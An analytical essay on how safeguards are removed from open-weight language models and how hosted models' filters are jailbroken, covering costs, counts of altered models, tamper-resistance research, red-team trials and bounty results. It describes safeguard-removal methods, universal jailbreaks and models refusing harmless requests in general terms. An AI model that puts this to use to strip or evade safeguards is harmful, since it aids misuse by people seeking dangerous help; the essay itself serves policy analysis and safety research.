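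The largest models still cost more to alter. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's findings, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Very large models don't fit on a laptop, so most people would have to rent machines both to alter one and to use it afterward. Renting takes money rather than skill, and the expense is small compared with training. Olmo 3, a much weaker model, took $2.75 million of chip time, which would pay for more than 2,000 removals at Vonk's price.

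Every leading open-weight model seems to be vulnerable to safeguard tampering. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that an international team tested 21 of the most popular ones and tampered with the safeguards of all of them. The team consisted of specialists, so its success is better evidence of the models' vulnerability than of how much skill an attacker needs.

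### Counting altered models

In 2024, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed about 600 models altered by one common method. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to Michigan Public. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Nebraska research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that models altered this way now outnumber those altered by all other methods.

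Other researchers have counted more broadly. Sokhansanj searched the site for a long list of keywords. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reported the result of a much simpler search. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to find models that lack safeguards, including those whose descriptions do not mention this.

| Date of count | Source | What was counted | Number |
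|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Michigan Public | Models altered in one common way | About 600 |
| July 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Collections of model files matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| Late 2025 | Casper | Models carrying either of two labels | About 7,000 |
| May 2026 | Michigan Public | Models altered in one common way | Over 6,000 |
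| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models carrying any of three labels | More than 6,500 |

Only the two figures from Michigan Public measure the same thing at different times, and they show a tenfold rise. The other figures depend heavily on the definition used. Casper's 2025 search for two labels found more models than Stokel-Walker reports for three labels the following summer, probably because the search methods differed rather than because the number fell. Lin and colleagues' total is the highest partly because it includes models that their developers never safety-tuned. The most popular entry on their list, a standard model with nearly 20 million downloads, is one of these, so it had no safeguards to remove.

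The tenfold rise in listed models may overstate the growth in the number of people altering them. Automated software lets one person alter dozens of models, and many listings are probably copies of the same model, compressed to different sizes for different computers. More than half of the listings that Sokhansanj found were in a format designed for home computers, and 18.5% of the listings (1,593) were on a single account that appears to belong to one person. New listings also tended to jump after companies published popular new models, so part of the growth follows the supply of models to alter.

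Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. The 8,608 Hugging Face listings in Sokhansanj's study had about 43.1 million downloads in total, but someone who rents a fresh machine every day and loads the same model onto it adds a download each time. For comparison, one ordinary Alibaba model had 38.4 million downloads, and the study's listings made up less than half a percent of everything on the site.

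The labels are fairly accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 test requests to 20 of the altered models, which complied with an average of 80.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Lin and colleagues ran a similar check with different requests and found compliance rates of 69.3% for models without safeguards and 23.1% for models with them.

Evidence of actual use is more limited. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 free programs built on models without safeguards. Most offered uncensored chat and erotic role-play, though some helped with hacking or wrote malicious code. The researchers also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. Stories like this show that some people with bad intentions have tried these models, but not how many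 have or whether the models helped them.

Harm is even harder to measure. Nathan Lambert, in a post that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises, pointed out that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, attackers rarely announce which model they used, and developers have no record of how their models are used on private machines. The best-documented harm so far involves image generators rather than language models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models, because these run privately and almost nobody can moderate them.

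### One expert and many users

People who want an altered model do not even need the equivalent of a bread machine, because they can download the loaf.

Researchers published findings about where models' refusals come from. Programmers turned the findings into free software, and hobbyists ran it on thousands of models and uploaded the altered versions. Others compressed those versions to fit home computers. These later groups needed less specialised skill than the researchers, and the person who downloads the model needs hardly any. The programmer who altered Gemma 4 in 90 minutes told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

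Sokhansanj's figures show how few people remove the safeguards from the models that others download. The 43.1 million downloads came from 1,303 accounts, an average of about 33,000 each. The top 20 accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads, or about 37 million. Even if there were ten downloads for every real user, those 20 accounts would have supplied more than 3 million people.

The average user's skill therefore matters very little. If a developer's safety tuning stopped 99% of the people who tried to remove it, the remaining 1% could share the altered model, and everyone else would soon have it. To prevent that, the developer would need a safeguard that stopped every capable person willing to publish.

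An altered model, unlike the bomb blueprints that China reportedly gave Pakistan, works as soon as the user runs it, and each copy is identical to the one the expert tested. Frontier training falls between the two in the skill it requires, because free training software has much of the skill built in, but the user must still manage a long run that can easily fail.

People also learn this skill from one another, but the contact is brief and can happen online, without the visits that British laser builders made to Canada. On the forums that Lin and colleagues studied, experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and shared their programs.

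Anyone who uses a model altered by a stranger has to trust that stranger. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. A person who lacks the skill to alter a model probably also lacks the skill to find a backdoor, and would not easily notice if the alteration had made the model less capable.

Because so few accounts supply most of the downloads, Hugging Face could in principle reduce the supply a good deal. It prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same maker and did not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues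 found that only 16.5% of the models on their list carried a content warning.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering altered models to everyone. Taking down the busiest accounts would mainly affect casual users, who would have to run the software themselves, and some would not bother. But a third of the models on Lin and colleagues' list had already spread to other sites, and the programmer told NPR that he was preparing to keep his software available if hosting sites began removing altered models.

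### The dispute over access

In April 2026, NCITE took altered models to Washington and let members of Congress question them. Students helped run the session (NCITE, 2026). The centre held another demonstration there in September, according to a second NCITE page. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another congressman, Gabe Evans, told Politico that the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, according to an article reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

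The session showed convincingly that such models answer, but the lawmakers could not judge whether the answers were any good. The history of Los Alamos suggests that building a bomb takes much more than a page of text about it. A plan for a kidnapping or a shooting takes much less skill to carry out, so the missing refusal could matter more for crimes like these. Samuel Hunter, who directs NCITE's academic research, worries more about encouragement than about information. He told NPR that some altered models respond to a violent idea with cheerful enthusiasm, which could draw an isolated person further into it.

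Defenders of altered models object to letting a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. The programmer quoted above complained to NPR about a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". He compares a model to a search engine and sees criminal use as a consequence of it being a tool. He also fears that if only powerful people can use unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

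His argument has some force, because models do refuse harmless requests, and the companies that develop them decide both what the models will discuss and who gets an exemption. It would be stronger if refusals were the only barrier between the public and the information, as with a banned book. Most of the information in a model came from public text, so a determined reader can often find it elsewhere. For the same reason, removing a refusal often gives a criminal little that was not already available. The exception is when a model does work, such as writing a program to break into a computer, rather than reciting facts.

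Altered models also have lawful uses. Schwartz told NPR they can help catch criminals and support security research, and Hunter said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that its abilities can help people who defend computer systems. Security teams may need a model that won't refuse to write a working attack on their own employer's software.

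People often confuse this dispute with a broader one over open-weight models. According to Newsroom America (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason to publish weights is to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. AISI adds that users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on the study of 21 models, calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability. None of these benefits requires a model without refusals, so someone can support open weights and still disapprove of people removing the refusals. But nobody has found a way to publish weights that people can adapt freely without also being able to remove the refusals.

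Many of the most vocal people in this debate also have a commercial interest in it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them, and his company has bought Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who urges caution, sells access to hosted models that compete with open ones. Arditi, whose research helped make safeguard removal easy, has a less obvious commercial interest and told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

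Developers mostly answer that they check a model before publishing it. Google told the Financial Times that removing safeguards was a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own models thoroughly before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk enough. Such checks are not very useful unless the developer tests what the model can do without its refusals, because somebody is likely to remove them on the day of release.

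## Making open models resist removal, and what a stripped model can do

A model without refusals will attempt anything a user asks, but it can only do what it has learned. With its safeguards removed, a small model that knows no virology will answer questions about viruses with confident nonsense. Accounts of safeguard removal often fail to distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer correctly, because an answer to a shocking question looks dangerous whether or not it is correct.

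Testers can distinguish what a model knows from whether it refuses by comparing versions with and without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, did this before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests in one hazardous test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. OpenAI made this change within three weeks, but changing what the model knew would probably have taken much longer.

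### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put refusal and ability into one formula:

E = C × A

C is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, correctly or not. A is the share of questions it answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. E is a rough measure of how much dangerous help the model would give, and the safety gap is the change in E when someone removes the safeguards.

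They applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests with safeguards intact, and with up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. If every stripped model complied 95% of the time, E would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. E stayed below 0.05 for most of the intact models at every size, because larger models were better at refusing as well as at answering. A developer that tests only the version it releases will therefore not notice how much more capable of answering dangerous requests each larger model would be without safeguards.

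The test overstates small models' ability. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology questions. The smallest Llama scored only nine points above that, so the real difference between small and large models is probably bigger than the formula implies. But the formula may overstate the danger at every size if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The pattern also held for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but both families are now old and had only ordinary safety tuning.

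### Whether removal damages the model

Removal would take more skill if a clumsy attempt usually ruined the model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless trivia questions, using another AI model to grade the answers. Answer quality fell by 10 to 30 percentage points in some cases, with larger models losing less, and hardly changed in others. The multiple-choice scores did not show the damage, so someone who checked only those might not notice it.

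Experts can avoid the loss. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers published a study of how dangerous they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a little adjustment brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. A beginner might do worse, but can download a version that a more careful person has altered.

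Casper and colleagues note that adapting a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident. Weakening safeguards therefore cannot depend on much tacit skill.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can instead try to limit the dangerous knowledge a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

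The filter first searched each document for words from a list of suspect terms, and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. The stricter version discarded every document the list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small AI model read some of the flagged documents and let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $6,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3.

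The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the hazardous biology test and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what earlier protections, added after pretraining, had withstood.

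It is still not much training. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The relatively harmless documents and test questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and really dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. If they are right, filtering turns a job that someone with a laptop could do into one that needs a specialist. But Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the material would be.

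O'Brien and colleagues list several other limits:

- The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. They were also weaker than other open models of their size.
- Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a weapon-maker would need.
- Somebody else might find a stronger attack than the ones they tried.
- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user gives it or that it finds through a search tool. The researchers point out that such a model may add little, since the user could have done the same search.

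They also tried adding false information about the hazardous subjects. They expected this to strengthen the protection, but it brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

Filtering training data does not work for everything a developer might want to suppress. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so a filter can catch most of them, but a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obliging. On this view, filtering can limit what a model can do but cannot make its refusals permanent.

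Filtering individual words and phrases out of training data may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to do equally badly on medical text. For their largest models, this was about a thirtieth as much compute when they removed documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when they removed words and phrases. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

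### Why filtering seemed to do less in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material with a filter it had built for an earlier model and roughly halving several collections of biology text. To test whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology text. The two models then did about equally well on biology.

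This result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies tested different things. The comparison with o4-mini seems to measure only the effect of halving the biology text, and a model trained on half of a large body of text can still learn most of what the whole contains. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the hazardous subject entirely, accepted the loss of many harmless documents, and compared models that were otherwise the same. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, but add that companies publish too little about what they removed to allow a precise comparison. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes only a narrow topic.

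Filtering has also been less durable in specialised biological models, which learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering limited the targeted ability of protein models without much harm to their other abilities, but did not necessarily survive further training. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how an AI engineer with no biology background partly undid the filtering of one biological model in a weekend, with help from an AI agent, for about $760. They judge the present risk low because better models were already public, and the improvement on examples the model had not seen was too small to be statistically significant.

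### Training a model to resist

Unlike filtering, which has to happen before pretraining, tamper-resistant training can start from a finished model. It is meant to change the weights so that attempts to bring back harmful behaviour make little progress, while ordinary users can still adapt the model. Some versions protect the model's refusals, and others are intended to remove hazardous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning.

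An early example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), presented its method as the first to hold up under the attacks its inventors tried. Other researchers have usually had less success reproducing such results. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a defence survives further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when someone else tested them. One step can use many examples, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. But later evaluations broke several defences, including some designed specifically to resist tampering.

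*TamperBench* (2026) tested a range of defences in a standard way and similarly found that current ones mostly fail. It also criticises earlier studies for using attacks and measures so different that readers cannot compare the results. Developers who test a defence only against familiar attacks tend to overestimate how well it works.

These defences also seem to take skill to use, and defending a model seems harder than stripping it. O'Brien and colleagues left the 2024 method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because others had found that it made models less fluent and did not reliably withstand further training.

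One likely reason is that unlearning tends to be as shallow as ordinary safety tuning. A model that seems to have forgotten a subject usually retains most of the knowledge and can recover it quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning as something researchers need to develop.

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the same view of a newer method that makes the weights of DNA models harder to retrain. It recommends the method only as an addition to other safeguards, because informed attackers recovered some of the blocked abilities. An attack on any of these defences has to succeed only once, since others can then download the stripped model.

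### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In the OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals and also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on chip time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers had OpenAI's best internal training methods, and they note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

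They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model from earlier that year, and with open-weight models from other companies.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
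| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The results of SecureBio's separate biology tests were a little less reassuring. The altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

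Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of web searches. The model overtook human experts on written questions but remained worse than them at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had prepared extra training data for that weakness. Hacking performance barely improved. The original model had not refused those tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

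OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release gpt-oss, but some of its choices worked against that interest, such as comparing an enhanced gpt-oss with rival open models that it had not enhanced, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

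The study is good evidence that adding ability is much harder than removing refusals, but it is a weaker estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and the agent's tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A government with more time and its own specialists might have done better.

### Whether newer models have overtaken the result

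The finding about gpt-oss still stands, but it does not apply to the open-weight models of 2026. The difference is clearest in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not interfere.

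K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, contained a deliberate way in, and differed from the networks OpenAI had used. Even so, OpenAI's experts could not get gpt-oss through any simulated network without hints in 2025, and a year later an attacker could get much further with a model straight from its developer. Someone without rare skill may gain more ability by waiting for the next release than by trying to improve the current model.

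It is less clear how capable open-weight models are in biology. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that leading hosted models are less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones. If that holds for biology, open-weight models should have reached ChatGPT Agent's level by the summer of 2026. But the estimate comes from well-known general tests, and a developer could limit its model's biology capability by filtering the training data.

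Hosted models have meanwhile improved well beyond o3. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken its test of practical virology. SecureBio says the test covers tacit knowledge, and OpenAI says the same of some of its own biology tests, but questions with written answers cannot test tacit knowledge in the strict sense. A high score suggests that models are acquiring much of the undisclosed knowledge that used to pass between laboratories by conversation, but it does not show that their users have the manual skill to do the work.

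Many open-weight models also have few biology refusals to remove. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 hosted and open-weight models on biology questions that SecureBio thinks a model should decline. Refusal rates ranged from below 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate.

### Where skill is still needed

Teaching a model virology, unlike removing its refusals, requires someone who knows virology to judge the result. The attacker also has to find the right material and recognise mistakes in it. An attacker can rent chips and may soon be able to leave most of the programming to an AI agent, as the engineer in the $760 experiment did. Choosing and checking the material is harder to delegate, at least until models are reliable enough in the subject to do it.

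This makes access to data more important, because if an agent can do the programming, a lack of data may be the main obstacle to an attacker who wants to give the model the missing ability. Righetti and colleagues recommend that governments restrict the most hazardous new biological datasets to people with verified identities and approved uses. These restrictions work best on data that nobody has published yet.

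Few groups could add a serious new ability to a model, and they have less reason to publish the result than hobbyists have to publish a model without refusals. A state weapons programme, for example, would presumably keep its version secret. But the modified model would be as easy to copy as any other, so a leak could give the ability to people who could never have added it themselves.

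## Getting past the safeguards of hosted models

Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model must get past the developer's filters and account checks, because they have no copy of its weights to alter.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, depends heavily on such filters. Its filters detect requests about hacking or hazardous biology and pass them to an older, less capable model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version without those restrictions that only vetted partners can use.

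Most such filters are classifiers, programs trained on examples to recognise harmful requests or answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both check every conversation with a fast classifier and use a slower, more accurate one on whatever looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this arrangement adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

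People who test these defences mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many different forbidden requests. Someone who has one doesn't need to find a new approach for each request.

### How long attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's specialists tried to get each one to answer biology questions it was supposed to refuse. They got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute does not name the systems, so some of the difference may reflect different developers rather than the later release date.

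Seven hours is still only one working day. The institute had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. In its safety report on the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours.

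Anthropic's trials look much more reassuring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, a private one for invited testers and a public one. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions, ten in the private trial and eight in the public one. Anthropic later tested its second generation of classifiers. SC Media reports the results of a bounty programme for Fable 5 that offered outsiders money for finding weaknesses.

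| Trial | People | Total hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial, first classifiers | 183 | Over 3,000 | None |
| Public trial, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | 1 |
| Second-generation classifiers, 2026 | Not stated | Over 1,700 | None |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Not stated | About 1,000 | None |

The private trial makes the defence look better than it was, because the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. But the contrast with the British results comes more from how the hours were counted. Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including those who failed, while the institute counted the time its own specialists took to succeed. The average participant in the public trial spent about 11 hours on it. Anthropic does not report how long the winning team of two spent.

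If every hour of work on the public trial had been equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, one success in 3,700 hours would give someone who worked for seven hours about a 1 in 500 chance. The institute's specialists succeeded against every system they tried. The systems were different, and some of the institute's were probably easier, but a gap that wide suggests that success depends heavily on who is attacking.

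### Which systems and which harms

The institute found large differences even among recent systems. Some could be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. Protection also varied by subject within a single model, with biological weapons among the best protected. The institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects.

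It suggests that a subject is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. Hacking has many, since defenders need to look for the same flaws in a computer system as attackers do. A developer that blocks every request to find flaws will lose defenders as customers, while one that allows most of them makes it easier for attackers to disguise malicious requests as ordinary ones.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort on defences seemed to matter more.

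The seven hours it took to defeat the strongest system are a barrier only to attackers who need that particular system. Anyone who could manage with a less capable model can use a poorly defended one, or an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed. The institute's specialists defeated the weaker hosted systems about as quickly as they defeated open-weight ones.

Defences have improved since that report, at least by the developers' own measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, which used mostly simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Such comparisons can be unfair to the older model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI designed some of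 its test attacks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

Outside testers also had less success with Astra. Four private companies failed to find a jailbreak that both broke OpenAI's rules and left the model able to do useful work. OpenAI's own staff did find new jailbreaks that helped with hacking, and the company added protections against them. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9% of the biology requests it thought a model should decline, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked more harmless requests, about 5%, up from 1%.

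### What the testers had that outsiders lack

A criminal would probably need longer than the institute's specialists did. When the specialists tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let them read the exact wording of its rules and the reasoning of the model that enforces those rules, and immediately showed them which messages its filters had flagged. An outsider sees only that a request has failed and has to guess why.

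Anthropic's public trial also gave participants help that a real attacker might not have. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out whether they were any good. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged while participants sent more than 300,000 messages. In normal use, someone who keeps setting off the filters attracts attention, and OpenAI, for example, can put that person's account under stricter rules or close it.

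Losing an account is less of a setback if it is easy to open another. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A well-organised group could presumably keep practising despite many bans, but a lone beginner might run out of accounts before learning much. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its specialists, though it gives no measurement.

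In other ways the trials make the task look harder than it is, because a person who wants one dangerous answer does not need a universal jailbreak. Three more participants in Anthropic's public trial got through all eight questions with methods that were not fully universal, and the Fable 5 bounty produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. Anthropic told ITPro that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks like these (*Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

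Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, as clumsy safeguard removal can. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. The most skilful attacks avoid this. OpenAI found one in its own testing that barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of hacking tasks. With the company's blocking turned off, the model scored 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

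### Finding a jailbreak and using one

Four of the 339 entrants in the public trial, about 1%, got through all eight questions. This fits with the skill being rare, but every hard contest has few winners, and these four may have worked longest. The evidence for a rare skill would be stronger if the same people kept winning against different systems.

OpenAI brings back many of the same testers for each new model because, it says, they "build their knowledge and techniques of attacks over time". Some of what they learn is undisclosed information about OpenAI's rules and filters, which the company could write down for a newcomer. The rest sounds more like the skill of the Moscow physicist who adjusted his sapphire for days, since both come from long practice at noticing which small changes help. Nobody seems to have tested whether a good manual could replace that practice.

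Using somebody else's jailbreak can take much less skill. The institute succeeded in ten minutes by exploiting a known weakness, and its specialists probably didn't need most of their expertise once they had found the description. This is very different from the gas laser, which none of the scientists Collins interviewed had managed to build from written sources alone.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in a draft scale for rating how serious a hacking jailbreak is. The scale has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and how much effort and expertise it takes to turn it into a working attack. Availability scores range from highest for a published technique to lowest for one that takes months of specialist work to find. Another score measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, and it is lower if only a hacking expert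 could tell the model's good output from its bad.

Written techniques can still work on models released after the one they were made for. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that the bug-bounty company 0DIN tested Fable 5 with jailbreaks it already knew and found that 11 worked on the day of release. The company had counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. Its testing of Fable 5 ended early, so the true figure is probably higher than 11, and its business depends on finding jailbreaks. Even so, most of the old techniques seem to have stopped working within two model releases.

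Software may also take over some of the search for new jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods become widely available, finding a jailbreak will depend less on practice and more on access to computing power. Developers have plenty of computing power. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. Developers can also search before release and with full knowledge of their own filters, so automation may help them at least as much as attackers.

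### What a repair changes

OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks, and it tests each new model against the jailbreaks it found before. The attack that had left GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking score almost unchanged scored 10.0% with OpenAI's original safeguards on. After the company strengthened them, the attack scored zero, so anyone relying on it would have needed a new method.

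After a jailbreak is fixed, the person who found it can look for another. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that the British institute reported in GPT-5.6, but the institute still expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Each fix makes a written technique less useful, but the finder keeps the skill that produced it. People who want to keep getting past a well-defended hosted model's safeguards therefore need continuing access to someone who can find jailbreaks, or to software that can.

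Once an expert has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, people can run the altered copy for as long as they want without further expert help.

A company can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the American government cited the risk of a jailbreak. Hall attributes the suspension to a single jailbreak that had spread online, while ITPro says the government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers.

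Fable 5 later became available again worldwide. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block more borderline requests than on earlier models, including many harmless ones. The suspension hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, but no developer of an open-weight model could have suspended access this way.

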